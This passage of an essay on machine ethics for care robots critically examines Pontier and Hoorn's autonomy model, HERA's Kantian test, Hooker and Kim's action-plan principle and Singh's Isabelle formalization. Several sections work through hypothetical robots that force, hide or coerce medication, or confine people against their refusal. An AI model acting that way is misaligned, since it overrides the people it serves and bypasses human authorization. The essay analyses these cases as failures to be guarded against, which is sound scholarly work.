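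The next case is the religious refusal that MedEthEx also learned from. Because the decision is fully autonomous, accepting it scores 1 on autonomy, and the other numbers stay the same. The total for accepting is 1 − 0.74 − 0.52 = −0.26, which is still below the alternative's 0.76. Pontier and Hoorn got the right answer, to accept, by adding a rule that gives 2 extra points to an action that serves autonomy to the maximum. This raises the total for accepting to 1.74.

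With this rule the reasoner agreed with the ethicists on all six cases. Only the religious refusal needed the rule, but no choice of weights could have replaced it. In the chemotherapy case, where the patient has convinced himself that he has no cancer, trying again wins only if the weights for harm and benefit add up to more than 1. For the religious refusal to stand without the rule, they would have to add up to less than 0.75. This supports a warning from Anderson, Anderson and Armen, which Pontier and Hoorn cite, that simple weights cannot express how the duties relate. Giving autonomy more weight does not make a fully autonomous refusal decisive, as it is supposed to be.

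The rule makes the outcome depend heavily on the autonomy score. Pontier and Hoorn wonder whether a religious leader might be pressuring the religious patient. If somebody lowered his autonomy score from 1 to 0.9 for that reason, accepting would lose its 2 points and fall to −0.36, and the worker would have to keep arguing with him. Hooker and Kim's shareholder example also applies here to some extent, because Pontier and colleagues want the system to serve everyone in a situation. If it added up everyone's benefits, enough small ones would eventually outweigh the 2 points.

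The protection can also be lost if a robot weighs morality against other things. Pontier and Hoorn say that moral reasoning should be decisive in a system that advises doctors, but that a companion robot could give it a bit less weight. *Moral Coppélia* has a formula for this that adds the morality of an action to its usefulness for the robot's own goals and its expected effect on the robot's simulated emotions. A companion robot's other goals could then outweigh a refusal that a system advising doctors would have to respect.

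### Why freedom from interference was not enough

People often equate autonomy with self-determination, meaning that others do not influence what a person does. In *Autonomy in psychiatry*, Widdershoven, Berghmans and Molewijk argue that talk of patients' rights has led psychiatry to read autonomy one-sidedly, as protection from unwanted interference. But a man in a psychosis may be unable to decide anything even when nobody interferes with him. Pontier and colleagues therefore also require that a person can make a well-considered choice that fits their plans for their life. They call the two parts negative and positive autonomy, after the philosopher Isaiah Berlin's distinction between negative and positive liberty.

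Each part has three conditions, which the model scores from 0 to 1. The examples here apply them to the woman who refuses her tablet.

| Part of autonomy | Condition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Negative | Physical integrity | Nobody holds her wrists |
| Negative | Mental integrity | Nobody tricks her or wears her down |
| Negative | Privacy | The robot does not send her son a video of the argument |
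| Positive | Information | She knows what the tablet does and what happens without it |
| Positive | Cognitive functioning | She can weigh those facts |
| Positive | Reflection | She has considered why a clear head matters to her |

The model combines them as follows:

- Negative autonomy = (*w*₁ × privacy) + (*w*₂ × mental integrity) + (*w*₃ × physical integrity)
- Positive autonomy = information × cognitive functioning × reflection
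- Autonomy = negative autonomy × positive autonomy

*Moral Coppélia* adds the negative conditions because a person who loses some privacy can still have plenty of control over her body and mind. It multiplies the positive conditions because each is useless without the others. Someone who knows nothing about a treatment cannot decide well about it, however clever she is. The paper does not give values for the three weights, so the calculations below make them equal.

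Suppose the woman fully understands her tablet, and scores 1 for information and 0.9 for both cognitive functioning and reflection. Nobody interferes with her, so her autonomy is 1 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. If she has confused the tablet with one she took an hour ago, her information score might be only 0.2, and her autonomy would drop to about 0.16. The Andersons' medication robot could not distinguish between these refusals, but a robot using this model can. It also has a reason to explain the mistake, since correcting it would bring her autonomy back to 0.81.

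Multiplication also has drawbacks. A person who scores 0.8 on each positive condition gets a positive autonomy of only 0.51, although most people would call her perfectly able to run her life. If the 2-point rule still applied, hardly anybody would qualify, because the result reaches 1 only when all six scores are perfect. Respect for a refusal normally rests on a basic status that most adults have, which a sliding scale does not represent very well.

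The effect on people with little positive autonomy is worse. Suppose the robot forces the tablet on the woman, which reduces her physical integrity to 0 and her mental integrity to 0.5. Her negative autonomy falls from 1 to 0.5, and her autonomy from 0.81 to about 0.41. If she had severe dementia and a positive autonomy of 0.1, the same force would lower her autonomy only from 0.1 to 0.05. If her positive autonomy were 0, the force would not change her score at all. The reasoner's duty to prevent harm could still count her distress, but she might feel none if the robot watched her undress through a camera. A person who cannot make decisions still has a claim not to be handled or watched at will. A designer could protect that claim by scoring negative autonomy separately as well as multiplying it by positive autonomy.

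Confinement does not fit neatly into any category. Locking the front door neither touches the woman's body nor reduces her privacy, so covering it would require a broader definition of physical or mental integrity.

### What matching the judge showed

*Robots That Stimulate Autonomy* reports that the system matched the judge's decision in "a number of law cases about medical ethical decisions". In some of these Dutch court cases, according to Pontier and colleagues, long-term positive autonomy mattered more than short-term negative autonomy, and coercion by the court seemed justified. Their 2014 summary gives neither the number of cases nor the scores that went into them.

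Those scores matter more than the formula. A court judgment does not contain a figure for reflection, so someone has to read it and supply one. Suppose a patient has 0.8 for information and 0.6 for cognitive functioning, and that compulsory treatment would reduce his negative autonomy to 0.6 while raising his positive autonomy to 0.45. Treating him gives an autonomy of 0.27. If his reflection is 0.5, leaving him alone gives 0.24, so treatment is better, but if it is 0.6, leaving him alone gives 0.29, so treatment is worse. Nobody can measure reflection to within a tenth, and someone who already knows the verdict could easily choose the figure that produces it without meaning to cheat.

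The match shows that the six conditions can express considerations that judges weigh, and that the formula can put coercion ahead of freedom or behind it, as the case requires. It is weak evidence that the system would reach the right verdict from the facts alone. Stronger evidence would require clinicians to score new cases before the court ruled. The 2014 paper's experiment with 153 participants does not provide that evidence, because it predicted how likely people thought they were to commit crimes.

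A judge's verdicts also depend on the law at the time. *Autonomy and compulsory care in the Netherlands* explains that in 2020 a new act replaced the 1994 Dutch law on psychiatric admission. The old law required compulsory psychiatric care to take place in a hospital, while the new one also allows other forms of care. A reasoner that perfectly reproduced the earlier verdicts might now recommend admission where a court would choose something milder. Law and medical ethics can also conflict at any given time. Pontier and Hoorn point out that a fully autonomous request for euthanasia would get the same scores as the religious refusal of the antibiotic, yet many countries forbid euthanasia.

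Under the Dutch procedure, the carers who want to impose treatment do not authorize it themselves. *Autonomy and compulsory care in the Netherlands* describes how a civil judge normally decides, with the mayor authorizing temporary care in emergencies. A robot that used the model's formula and acted on the result would lack this safeguard, because it would both propose the treatment and authorize it.

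### Restricting a person now to free them later

Pontier and Widdershoven designed their system partly for robots that need to "constrain the negative autonomy of a person to stimulate positive autonomy". *Moral Coppélia* gives the example of a patient who goes into rehab. The clinic temporarily restricts his freedom so that he can think and reflect better afterwards.

Suppose he starts with 0.9 for information, 0.5 for cognitive functioning and 0.4 for reflection, which gives an autonomy of 0.18. In the clinic his negative autonomy falls to 0.6, which lowers his autonomy to about 0.11. If the treatment works, he leaves with 0.9, 0.9 and 0.8, and an autonomy of 0.65, so the restriction looks well worth imposing.

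But the published formulas have no term for how long a restriction lasts or how likely it is to fail. If a robot compared only the start and the end, any chance of success would justify locking him up. Counting the months does little to change this. He loses 3 × 0.07 = 0.21 over three months in the clinic and gains 0.47 for each month after a successful treatment, so he is better off within about two weeks of leaving. Even with a one in ten chance of success, the expected gain would cover the loss in about five months.

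The same arithmetic could lead a robot to restrict people who are perfectly capable. Suppose a compulsory three-month course in reflection would raise the woman with the tablet from 0.81 to 0.9. At the same level of restriction, she would lose 0.97 in total and gain 0.09 a month, which would make up for the loss in eleven months. A robot that maximized this quantity over her lifetime would enrol her.

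Berlin warned of something like this in his 1958 lecture *Two Concepts of Liberty*. He described negative liberty as the area in which others leave a person free to act, and positive liberty as being one's own master. The second idea encourages people to divide a person into a higher, rational self and a lower, impulsive self. Somebody else can then claim to know what the higher self wants, override what the person says, and call the result her freedom. Berlin accepted that coercing people for their own good may sometimes benefit them, but he objected to the claim that their true selves have willed it and so they are not being coerced.

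The model partly avoids this danger. It records the clinic's locked door as a loss of negative autonomy, so the coercion stays visible. But it then multiplies that loss by the expected gain to produce a single figure for "autonomy". A robot that reported only that figure could say it had made a man more autonomous by confining him, which is the redescription of coercion that Berlin objected to.

A defender of Pontier and Widdershoven can reply that restoring a lost capacity is different from imposing a value. Drying out enables an alcoholic to think about his drinking without determining what he concludes. Information, cognitive functioning and reflection are procedural conditions, and none of them requires a person to put health first. Pontier and colleagues make this point with Jehovah's Witnesses, who may refuse a blood transfusion after careful reflection. Their positive autonomy is high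 even though the choice may kill them.

This is a good reply, and it suggests a test. A restriction meant to restore a capacity can succeed even if the person then makes a choice the carers dislike. A man who leaves the clinic clear-headed and decides to keep drinking has regained his positive autonomy, and the robot has no grounds for sending him back. Pontier and Widdershoven's example fails this test. They imagine a robot that tries to get a patient "to make a healthier choice", which measures success by what the patient chooses. By that measure, promoting positive autonomy is no different from doing good.

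Reflection is the condition most open to abuse. A carer who thinks no thoughtful person would refuse the tablet will tend to treat the woman's refusal as a sign that she has not reflected. The robot would then have a low score for her reflection that was really based on the carer's opinion of her decision.

The reply also applies only to capacities that a person can regain. Detoxification, treatment for psychosis and a cure for an infection that causes confusion can all restore a person's judgement. Confining a woman with advanced dementia will not restore hers, so a robot cannot justify limiting her autonomy now as a way to give her more later.

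### Capacity for one decision at one time

All of this assumes that the robot knows how well the person can decide. Johan Hoorn, who helped to build the reasoner, writes in a chapter of van Rysewyk and Pontier's *Machine Medical Ethics* (2015) that a care robot should test whether a person's cognitive abilities are intact or degraded. Autonomy keeps its priority if they are intact, but any of the other principles can override it if they are degraded. Hoorn allows that the ranking need not be so strict. He also gives an example in which a robot holds out a forkful of mashed potato and the patient runs the fork through her hair as if it were a comb. The test would be hard here because she may be confused or may be enjoying herself.

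Doctors and lawyers usually assess a person's capacity for a particular decision rather than sorting people into intact and degraded. *Ethics of assertive outreach* (Liégeois, Berghmans and Destoop, 2021), a paper on offering psychiatric care to people who have not sought it, defines decision-making capacity as the ability to take responsibility for a specific choice. A woman may be unable to manage her savings but able to decide whether to have a bath. In England and Wales, capacity under the Mental Capacity Act 2005 depends on whether a person can understand, retain and weigh the relevant information and communicate a decision. Adults are presumed to have capacity, and an unwise decision does not by itself show that they lack it.

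That test is easier to pass than the model's. The Act does not require a person to have reflected on her fundamental values, so someone who refuses a tablet on a whim can have full legal capacity but a positive autonomy near 0. The law's approach seems better for a robot, because people are entitled to make ordinary decisions without such reflection.

Capacity also changes over time. Many people with dementia are more confused in the evening than in the morning, and an infection can make an old person delirious for a few days. A score of 0.8 that a doctor entered on Monday may be too high or too low by Thursday. If the robot keeps using a low score after the person has recovered, it will go on overriding them.

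A more technical problem is that doctors may already account for harm when they set the score. Buchanan and Brock argued that the standard for capacity should rise with the risk, so that a patient needs to show more understanding to refuse a life-saving drug than to refuse a vitamin. A doctor who follows them would give the same patient a lower score when the drug matters more. The reasoner then adds the harm as a separate duty, so it counts the danger against her refusal twice.

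People who work with or live in care homes already judge refusals by what is at stake. *Which Values Matter to Socially Assistive Robots in Elder Care Settings?* (2025) found that every group consulted would let a resident refuse when a robot reminded them of a therapy session. Some put safety first when a refusal might leave staff unable to find the resident. A robot could accept a refusal of therapy without measuring the resident's capacity, since a missed session rarely does serious harm.

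### Earlier wishes and dementia

Even an accurate score would not settle whose decision counts when a person with dementia wants something her earlier self rejected. In *Life's Dominion* (1993), Ronald Dworkin discussed Margo, a real woman with Alzheimer's disease. A medical student who visited her said she was one of the happiest people he had known. She read mysteries, though her place in the book jumped around from day to day, and she repeatedly painted much the same picture. Dworkin asked what we should do if Margo, years before, had signed a document refusing treatment for any other life-threatening illness once she had Alzheimer's. Suppose she now has pneumonia that antibiotics would cure.

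Dworkin answers by distinguishing two kinds of interest. Experiential interests are in having enjoyable experiences, such as painting. Critical interests are in making one's life as a whole good by one's own standards. Dworkin thinks we respect autonomy because it lets people shape their lives according to their own character. Margo can no longer do that, so her earlier decision remains her most recent autonomous one, and treating her pneumonia would violate her autonomy. Dworkin concedes that we might find it unforgivable to let such a happy woman die, but he thinks that if we treat her, we should admit that we are overriding her autonomy.

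Rebecca Dresser replied in *Dworkin on Dementia* (1995) that the policy would sacrifice a living patient to a document. Healthy people often know little about what dementia will be like, and Margo could not have foreseen how much she would enjoy her life with it. Many people take each day as it comes rather than live by an overall plan. Dementia may also change someone so much that the woman who signed was, in the relevant sense, a different person. Dresser would treat Margo because Margo now benefits from being alive.

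Dresser's case is strongest when the patient is plainly content and the earlier document rests on a mistaken picture of dementia. It is weaker when the document expresses a conviction, such as a religious one, that never depended on how pleasant the illness would be. Agnieszka Jaworska argued in 1999 that many people with dementia can still value things, that is, think them right or worthwhile, even when they can no longer grasp the story of their lives. They may need help to act on those values. If Jaworska is right, the model's multiplication is a mistake for such people, because a low score for cognitive functioning cancels a value they still hold.

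The reasoner does not represent earlier wishes, but a designer could produce either answer by choosing whether to score Margo as she was or as she is now. An example could use the 2012 weights and assume that following the document scores −1 on both preventing harm and doing good, while treating her scores 1 on both.

| Whose autonomy the designer enters | Follow the document | Give antibiotics | Result |
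|---|---|---|---|
| Margo today, scored 0 for both options | 0 − 0.74 − 0.52 = −1.26 | 0 + 0.74 + 0.52 = 1.26 | Treat her, as Dresser would |
| Margo when she signed, scored 1 and −0.5 | 1 − 0.74 − 0.52 + 2 = 1.74 | −0.5 + 0.74 + 0.52 = 0.76 | Do not treat her, as Dworkin's account of autonomy implies |

A care robot will more often face small versions of this conflict. For example, a man who was a vegetarian for fifty years but no longer remembers it might smell sausages and ask the robot for one. Nobody's life is at risk, but the robot still has to decide whether to bring it.

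### What somebody would have to tell the robot

A robot in the home of the woman from the tablet example can get some of the inputs itself. It can track whether it has touched her or switched on a camera, and it can ask her to explain in her own words what the tablet is for. People would have to supply most of the other inputs.

| What the model needs | Who could supply it |
|---|---|
| Her ability to decide about this tablet today | A clinician, with a time at which the assessment expires |
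| How far she has reflected | She herself, or someone who knows her and has no stake in the answer |
| The likely harm and benefit of missing a dose | Her doctor |
| The weights for privacy, mind, body and the three duties | The designer, ideally after asking the people the robot will serve |
| How long a restriction would last, and its chance of restoring her judgement | A clinician, once a designer had added these terms to the formulas |
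| Her earlier wishes, and whether they outrank what she says now | She could record the wishes while well, but the ranking is a moral and legal decision |
| Who may authorize an interference | The law, which in the Dutch psychiatric cases requires a judge or, in an emergency, a mayor |

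## Kant's rules on respect for persons in formal logic

The Andersons' medication robot and the Amsterdam reasoner treat autonomy as one duty among several, so enough harm or benefit can usually outweigh it. Kant's humanity formula, published in 1785, by contrast requires us to treat humanity, in ourselves and in everyone else, always as an end and "never merely as a means". The word "merely" allows for ordinary dealings, so a passenger may use a taxi driver as a means of getting home as long as she also treats him as someone with purposes of his own. But Kant thought no amount of good could justify using a person merely as a means.

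Respect therefore rules out some actions before anyone compares the benefits of the rest. *Taking Principles Seriously* (Kim, Hooker and Donaldson, 2021) puts this into a formula. An action must produce at least as much total benefit as the alternatives, but an alternative counts only if it respects autonomy and would still work if everyone acted on the same reasons. Under this formula, the company may not send a manager to prison on false testimony to raise its share price, however many shareholders would gain.

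### Means and ends in the HERA library

*A Formalization of Kant’s Second Formulation of the Categorical Imperative* (Lindner and Bentzen, 2018) turns the humanity formula into a test that a computer can run. Lindner and Bentzen built the test into HERA (Hybrid Ethical Reasoning Agent), a Python library for robots and other artificial agents. They wanted a rule exact enough to decide particular cases, and they do not claim to interpret Kant correctly.

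A programmer describes each situation to HERA as a causal agency model, which has eight parts. In one example, Bob gives Alice flowers only because Celia will be happy to see Alice thrilled.

| Part of the model | Bob's flowers |
|---|---|
| Actions | Bob gives the flowers |
| Background facts | None |
| Consequences | Alice is happy, Celia is happy |
| Equations | Alice is happy if Bob gives the flowers, and Celia is happy if Alice is |
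| People who count morally | Bob, Alice and Celia |
| Effects on people | Alice's happiness is good for Alice, and Celia's is good for Celia |
| Goals of the action | Celia is happy |
| Situations | Which action the agent takes, and which background facts hold |

HERA uses a simple test for causes. One thing causes another if both happened and the second would not have happened without the first. The flowers cause Alice's happiness, which causes Celia's. Lindner and Bentzen then define their terms as follows:

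- An action treats someone as an **end** if at least one of its goals affects her positively and none affects her negatively.
- Under **Reading 1**, an action treats someone as a **means** if the action, or something it causes, affects her and also helps to bring about a goal.
- Under **Reading 2**, an action treats someone as a means if the action, or anything it causes, affects her at all.
- An action is **permissible** if it treats as an end everyone whom it treats as a means.

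Bob's gift makes Alice happy, and her happiness makes Celia happy, so he treats Alice as a means under both readings. His only goal is Celia's happiness, which does nothing for Alice, so he does not treat Alice as an end. HERA therefore forbids the gift, even though everybody gains from it. If Bob adds Alice's happiness to his goals, HERA permits the gift.

The two readings differ over side effects. In the trolley problem, someone can divert a runaway tram from a track with five people on it to a track with one. That person's death does not help save the five, so Reading 1 does not count him as a means and permits the diversion. Reading 2 counts him as a means because the diversion kills him, so it forbids the diversion. Lindner and Bentzen let the programmer choose between the readings. If a care robot knocked over a visitor while hurrying to a patient who had fallen, only Reading 2 would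 count the visitor as a means.

### The forced tablet passes

To show that an action can harm someone and still be permissible, Lindner and Bentzen also describe a man who amputates his own leg to survive. With the names changed, their model of this case also describes a robot that forces the tablet on the woman who refused it.

| | Bob amputates his leg | The robot forces the tablet on her |
|---|---|---|
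| Equation | He survives if he amputates | She avoids a stroke if the robot forces her |
| Effect of the action | Bad for Bob | Bad for her |
| Goal, and its effect | He survives, which is good for Bob | She avoids a stroke, which is good for her |
| Treats the person as a means? | Yes, under both readings | Yes, under both readings |
| Treats the person as an end? | Yes | Yes |
| HERA's verdict | Permissible | Permissible |

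The two cases differ in that Bob decides about his own leg, while the woman has said no, but the model does not represent this difference. HERA would also permit the robot to hide the tablet in her soup or lock the front door until she swallows it, since the goal in each case is good for her. A test that permits these acts but forbids Bob's flowers leaves out something important in Kant.

Adding her refusal to the model would not change the verdict. A programmer could enter "she refuses" as a background fact and "the robot overrules her" as a consequence that is bad for her, but the definition of an end covers only the action's goals, and overruling her is not one of them.

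Olson (2026) objects in *Formalizing Kantian Ethics* that Lindner and Bentzen rely on an informal and subjective notion of how an action affects people. The objection is fair, but a better notion would not protect the woman either. Even if she filled in the positive and negative effects herself, she would probably agree that avoiding a stroke is good for her, though she still objects to the force.

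Lindner and Bentzen's second principle makes the woman's position worse. Their basic test lets Bob stand by while Alice drowns, because he uses nobody by doing nothing. They therefore add that, among permissible actions, an agent should choose one whose goals benefit the most people, which obliges Bob to rescue Alice. Forcing the tablet on the woman has a goal that benefits one person. If the robot leaves her alone with no particular goal, it benefits nobody, so the added principle would require the robot to force her. A programmer could prevent this by listing her clear head as a goal of leaving her alone, which would produce a tie, but her protection would then depend on the programmer remembering to list it.

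Kant's discussion of false promises suggests a repair. According to Kant, someone who borrows money without meaning to repay it wrongs the lender partly because the lender could not agree to being used that way. Lindner and Bentzen also forbid the false promise, but because the borrower's goal leaves the lender worse off. A version closer to Kant would ask whether the person accepts both the goal and the way the agent pursues it. The woman accepts the goal of avoiding a stroke but rejects the robot's way of pursuing it, so a robot using this test could not force her.

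### Action plans that conflict

John Hooker, an operations researcher, and Tae Wan Kim, a business ethicist, start from what people intend to do. Hooker (2018) states their principle of autonomy in *Truly Autonomous Machines Are Ethical*: an agent must not choose an action plan that it is rationally constrained to believe is inconsistent with another agent's ethical action plan. "Rationally constrained" means that the agent could not reasonably believe otherwise.

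An action plan is an intention to do something for certain reasons if certain circumstances hold. Plans are conditional because deciding to act for a reason means deciding to act if that reason applies. For example, someone who decides to cross the road to catch a bus has a plan like "if I want a bus, and the stop is across the street, and no cars are coming, I will cross".

This allows a robot to use some force. In a later article, also titled *Truly Autonomous Machines Are Ethical*, Hooker and Kim (2019) imagine that you step into the road without noticing a car. Your robot companion shouts a warning, but you do not hear it, so the robot pulls you back. It has not violated your autonomy, because you planned to cross only if no car was coming.

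Kim and colleagues express the test in the notation of modal logic, the logic of what is possible and necessary. Suppose agent *a* has reasons *C* for action *A*, and another agent has reasons *C′* for action *A′*. Their plans are consistent when:

◇ₐP(*A* ∧ *A′*) ∨ ¬□ₐP(*C* ∧ *C′*)

P means that something is physically possible, ◇ₐ that *a* can rationally believe it, and □ₐ that rationality requires *a* to believe it. So the plans are consistent if *a* can rationally believe that both actions could happen, or need not believe that both sets of reasons could apply together. In the street example, the robot plans to stop you if a car is coming and you are about to cross. You cannot both cross and stay on the pavement, so the first condition fails. But your reasons include "no cars are coming" and the robot's include "a car is coming". These cannot both be true, so the second condition holds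 and the plans are consistent.

This agrees with Mill's account of the man on the unsafe bridge and explains why the case depends on the man's ignorance. If you had seen the car and decided to run across anyway, you would have had a different plan, and pulling you back would normally have conflicted with that plan. Hooker (2024), in *Integrating Reasoning Systems for Trustworthy AI*, adds that rules of this kind need no special logic for exceptions, because they apply to an action together with the reasons for it.

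Consent can also be expressed as a change to a person's plan. In Hooker and Kim's example, a robot operates on a patient who has signed a release, and complications stop him from travelling the next month. By signing, he changed his plan to "if there are no complications, I will travel", so the robot has not interfered with it. HERA cannot represent such a change.

Hooker derives the principle from the idea that a reason which justifies one person's action must justify the same action for anyone to whom it applies. Suppose someone overrides your plan for a certain reason. You could have the same reason to override his, so he is endorsing that too, and has in effect decided not to do what he has decided to do. A sincere paternalist might escape this argument by saying that if he ever foolishly refused a tablet, he would want a robot to make him take it. His own plans are then conditional on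 not being foolish, and they contain no contradiction. But the principle still protects the woman, because she has not made her plans conditional in that way.

### The refused tablet as a conflict of plans

The woman's plan is "if a tablet will make me drowsy, and I want a clear head, I will not swallow it". The robot's plan might be "if she refuses a tablet that would protect her, I will make her swallow it". All these reasons can hold at once, but the two actions cannot both happen, so the plans conflict and the robot may not force her. It may not hide the tablet in her soup either, since swallowing it without knowing defeats her plan just as much. The autonomy principle handles this case much better than HERA does.

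The autonomy principle does less well if she refuses because she thinks she has already taken the tablet. Her plan is then "if I have had today's tablet, I will not take another". She has not had it, so her reason contradicts the robot's, as in the street example, and forcing her does not conflict with this plan. Holding her wrists would interfere with other things she meant to do that morning, but putting the tablet in her soup might not, so the autonomy principle alone could permit it. Hooker and Kim's robot shouts before it pulls, but the principle does not require the shout. With a tablet there is nearly always time to explain, so a designer should add a rule that the robot must try to correct a mistake before it acts on one.

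Hooker and Kim discuss a milder case adapted from the Andersons. A nursing-home robot is instructed to tell the staff when a patient refuses medication, and a patient who refuses hers says she does not want them to know. They argue that telling the staff does not violate her autonomy, because her wish for secrecy is only a desire, not a plan to act. But suppose the medicine keeps her from becoming disoriented, and the staff confine disoriented patients to the building. If she plans to go out even while disoriented, telling the staff conflicts with that plan. The robot could still tell them if she had given informed consent to this policy when she moved in.

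This is more careful than the Andersons' rule, under which the robot notifies a doctor whenever a missed dose could cause harm. But the difference between a desire and a plan seems too small to determine whose privacy is protected. A patient who only wants her medical affairs kept private gets no protection, while one who plans to tell her daughter the news on Sunday does, because the robot's report might spoil that plan. People usually think both have a claim to privacy. Hooker and Kim's consent principle also leaves open whether a patient can later withdraw the consent she gave when she moved in.

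### What makes a plan "ethical"

The word "ethical" in the principle stops criminals from using it to protect their plans. If you try to steal someone's phone, your robot may grab your arm. Hooker and Kim reason that an unethical plan has no coherent reasons behind it, and so is not really an action plan. But the force must prevent only the unethical behaviour. A robot may not lock you in a closet to stop you from falsifying your tax return, because that would also prevent you from doing many ethical things.

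The difficulty is deciding which plans are unethical. Kim and colleagues call a plan unethical if it would defeat itself when everyone acted on it, if the agent cannot rationally believe that it produces as much total benefit as the ethical alternatives, or if it interferes with a plan that has neither fault. The second condition is dangerous for patients who refuse treatment. If the tablet would very probably prevent a stroke, the woman may be unable to believe that refusing it produces the most benefit overall. Her refusal would then be unethical, and overriding it would not count as violating her autonomy. The man who refuses a life-saving antibiotic on religious grounds could lose his protection in the same way.

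The woman has some defence, since the test depends only on what she can rationally believe, and she might reasonably value her clear mornings above a small reduction in risk. But her right to refuse would still depend on how good her reasons are. A designer who wanted to keep the limit firm could apply the benefit condition only to plans that affect other people. That would be closer to Mill's view, and it would still let the robot stop a thief.

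The definition also doesn't determine which of two conflicting plans should give way. The woman plans not to swallow the tablet, and the designer plans for the robot to make her swallow it. If both plans pass the other two conditions, each counts as unethical because it interferes with the other. Most people would say that the woman's plan takes priority because it is her body. The formula has no term for whose body it is, so somebody would have to tell the robot which decisions belong to which person.

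### Plans the robot has to guess

In the example so far, the woman has told the robot what she intends. Kim and colleagues show how a machine might proceed when nobody has told it, which is often the case. In their example, a pedestrian runs in front of a car while a second car follows closely behind. The first driver does not know what the pedestrian intends to do today, but can presume that he has plans which death or serious injury would ruin. Failing to brake would certainly conflict with those plans. Braking might injure the driver behind, but it might not, so it is consistent with that driver's plans. The first driver should therefore brake.

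The presumption is safe because almost every plan requires a person to be alive and uninjured, but smaller decisions are harder. Suppose an old man puts on his coat at ten at night and walks towards the front door, where his robot could block the way. If he wants some air, blocking him conflicts with his plan. If he is leaving because he thinks he has a night shift, but he retired twenty years ago, his reason is false and blocking him does not conflict with that plan. The robot cannot tell which reason he has from seeing him put on his coat, because he would do that in either case.

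The robot could ask him, but the principle gives it little reason to, because it forbids only conflicts that the robot is rationally constrained to believe exist. A robot that knows nothing about the man can reasonably suppose that he is confused, so it passes the test when it blocks the door, while a robot that has learned about his evening walks fails. The principle therefore lets a robot interfere more with people when it knows less about them. It should probably require a robot to treat people as meaning what they appear to mean unless it has evidence that they are mistaken.

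The braking example also shows that the test leaves out probability. Kim and colleagues say that braking is consistent with the other driver's plans even if she will probably crash. By the same reasoning, a robot would be allowed to give someone a sleeping pill that has a 90% chance of making her miss her morning train, because she might still wake up. Kim and colleagues leave such risks to the rule about total benefit. The person's plan to catch the train is then weighed against other considerations, which a limit on action was supposed to prevent.

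Hooker adds a principle of joint autonomy for actions that affect several people. Someone who throws a bomb into a crowd can reasonably believe of each person there that this one will escape, but he cannot reasonably believe that they all will. The joint principle therefore forbids a plan that conflicts with a set of other people's ethical plans taken together, as long as those plans are consistent with each other. It would forbid a cleaning robot from blocking a care home's only lift all afternoon, because some resident will almost certainly want the lift, even though the robot cannot say which one.

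It is sensible to require that the plans be consistent with each other. If two residents each want the robot to take them to the garden at three o'clock and it can take only one, it has to disappoint somebody, and doing so does not violate the joint principle. But the principle only separates permitted actions from forbidden ones. It does not measure how much each bystander loses, so the robot cannot use it to work out which of two permitted routes through the building gets in people's way less.

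Kim and colleagues use logical notation to make their principles precise, but they do not provide a proof system. They suggest that software could generate and check the tests automatically, using facts from observation.

### What a theorem prover adds

*Automated Kantian Ethics* (Singh, 2022) does supply a proof system, but for a different rule of Kant's, the universal law formula, which requires people to act only on principles they could will everyone to follow. Singh wrote the formula as an axiom in a logic of obligation and added it to Isabelle, a program that checks proofs and can search for them. In Singh's version, a maxim, Kant's term for a principle of action, consists of the circumstances, the act and the goal. The axiom prohibits a maxim if the act would no longer achieve its goal once everyone acted on that maxim.

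Singh uses Isabelle to prove that lying is prohibited, given a definition of lying and the assumption that people stop believing a statement if everyone lies about it. A liar's goal requires somebody to believe him, so universal lying defeats it. Joking is permissible because a joke can succeed even if nobody believes it. Singh also wrote eight tests of what a Kantian system should do, such as never producing contradictory obligations. The system passes all eight, while Moshe Kroy's 1976 formalisation passes two. The perfect score is less impressive because Singh developed the system against these tests.

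The main benefit is that other people can inspect the reasoning. Isabelle lists the facts that a proof uses. Singh's system proves that you may lie to a murderer who comes to the door looking for his victim, and Singh supplies several assumptions about what the murderer would believe. According to a note in the proof, these assumptions went unused because they were too weak to produce a prohibition. So "permissible" here means only that the system found no prohibition against the lie. Checking the axiom by computer also revealed a mistake that a philosopher could easily miss. The axiom produces contradictions when a maxim's circumstances already include the act or the goal, as in "when I eat breakfast, I will eat breakfast", so Singh had to exclude such maxims.

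A human still has to supply the definitions, the background facts and the maxim. The choice of maxim can decide the result. In one of Singh's examples, a maxim of lying for easy money passes if it applies only to people called John Doe, because too few people have that name for their lies to destroy trust. Hooker and Kim describe a similar trick with a self-driving ambulance. Its designer wants to use the siren for trips that are not emergencies, and writes a separate instruction for every route and time of day. Each instruction covers so few trips that other drivers would still make way. They reply that the designer must test the real reason, which is to get patients there faster, and that if every ambulance acted on that reason, drivers would ignore sirens. They are right, but a theorem prover cannot check whether a designer has entered the real reason.

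The universal law formula, as Singh interprets it, does not protect the woman from force, even if the robot's maxim is honest. Suppose the maxim is "when someone refuses a tablet that would protect her, I will make her swallow it to protect her health". If every robot did this, the tablets would still work, so the maxim passes. A maxim of hiding tablets in soup might fail, because people who knew that every robot did it would stop eating the soup. The formula is therefore better at ruling out deceit than force.

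Olson's logic, published in April 2026, has the same gap. It represents a maxim as an action and a purpose, and it derives prohibitions on false promises and on murdering a rival for a job without any built-in list of wrong acts. It also permits a surgeon to cut into a willing patient to save her life, because surgery would still save lives if every surgeon did it. Olson describes the patient as willing, but the logic does not use this fact, so it would permit the same surgery on an unwilling patient.

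### Whether building a Kantian machine breaks Kant's rules

Ryan Tonkens argued in 2009 that a machine built to follow Kant's ethics might itself violate them. White writes in *Autonomous Reboot* that the objection starts from Kant's view that a moral agent must be both rational and free. A robot that can only follow its program is not free, so it is not a Kantian agent. If engineers built a robot that was free, they would have created a being with dignity in order to use it, and so would have treated it merely as a means. They would also owe it rights like those of a human being. A free robot could also choose to do wrong, which a care home, for example, would not want.

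Hooker accepts some of these consequences. On his account, if we chose to treat a household robot as an agent that acts on its own reasons, we could not throw it away because we wanted a new model, or lock it in a closet against its will while we were on holiday. He worries about a growing population of obsolete machines that nobody may ethically get rid of. White goes further and argues that we are morally required to build such agents and give them rights.

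A simpler reply, for anyone who only wants a robot that treats people properly, is that a machine can follow Kant's rule without being a Kantian agent. Hooker and Kim say that, for now, designers can build machines that are "ethical but not yet autonomous" by applying the principles to themselves. Kant distinguished doing what duty requires from doing it because duty requires it, and thought only the second had moral worth. A programmed robot does only the first. But the woman's claim is that nobody should force or trick her into taking the tablet, and a robot that leaves her alone because of its program satisfies that claim.

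Tonkens's objection is therefore a good reason not to build a free and rational robot carer, but it is no reason to leave Kant's limits out of an ordinary one. People then remain morally responsible. If a robot's rules allow it to crush a tablet into the woman's soup, its designer has treated her merely as a means.

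## Keeping a person's options open: the empowerment measure

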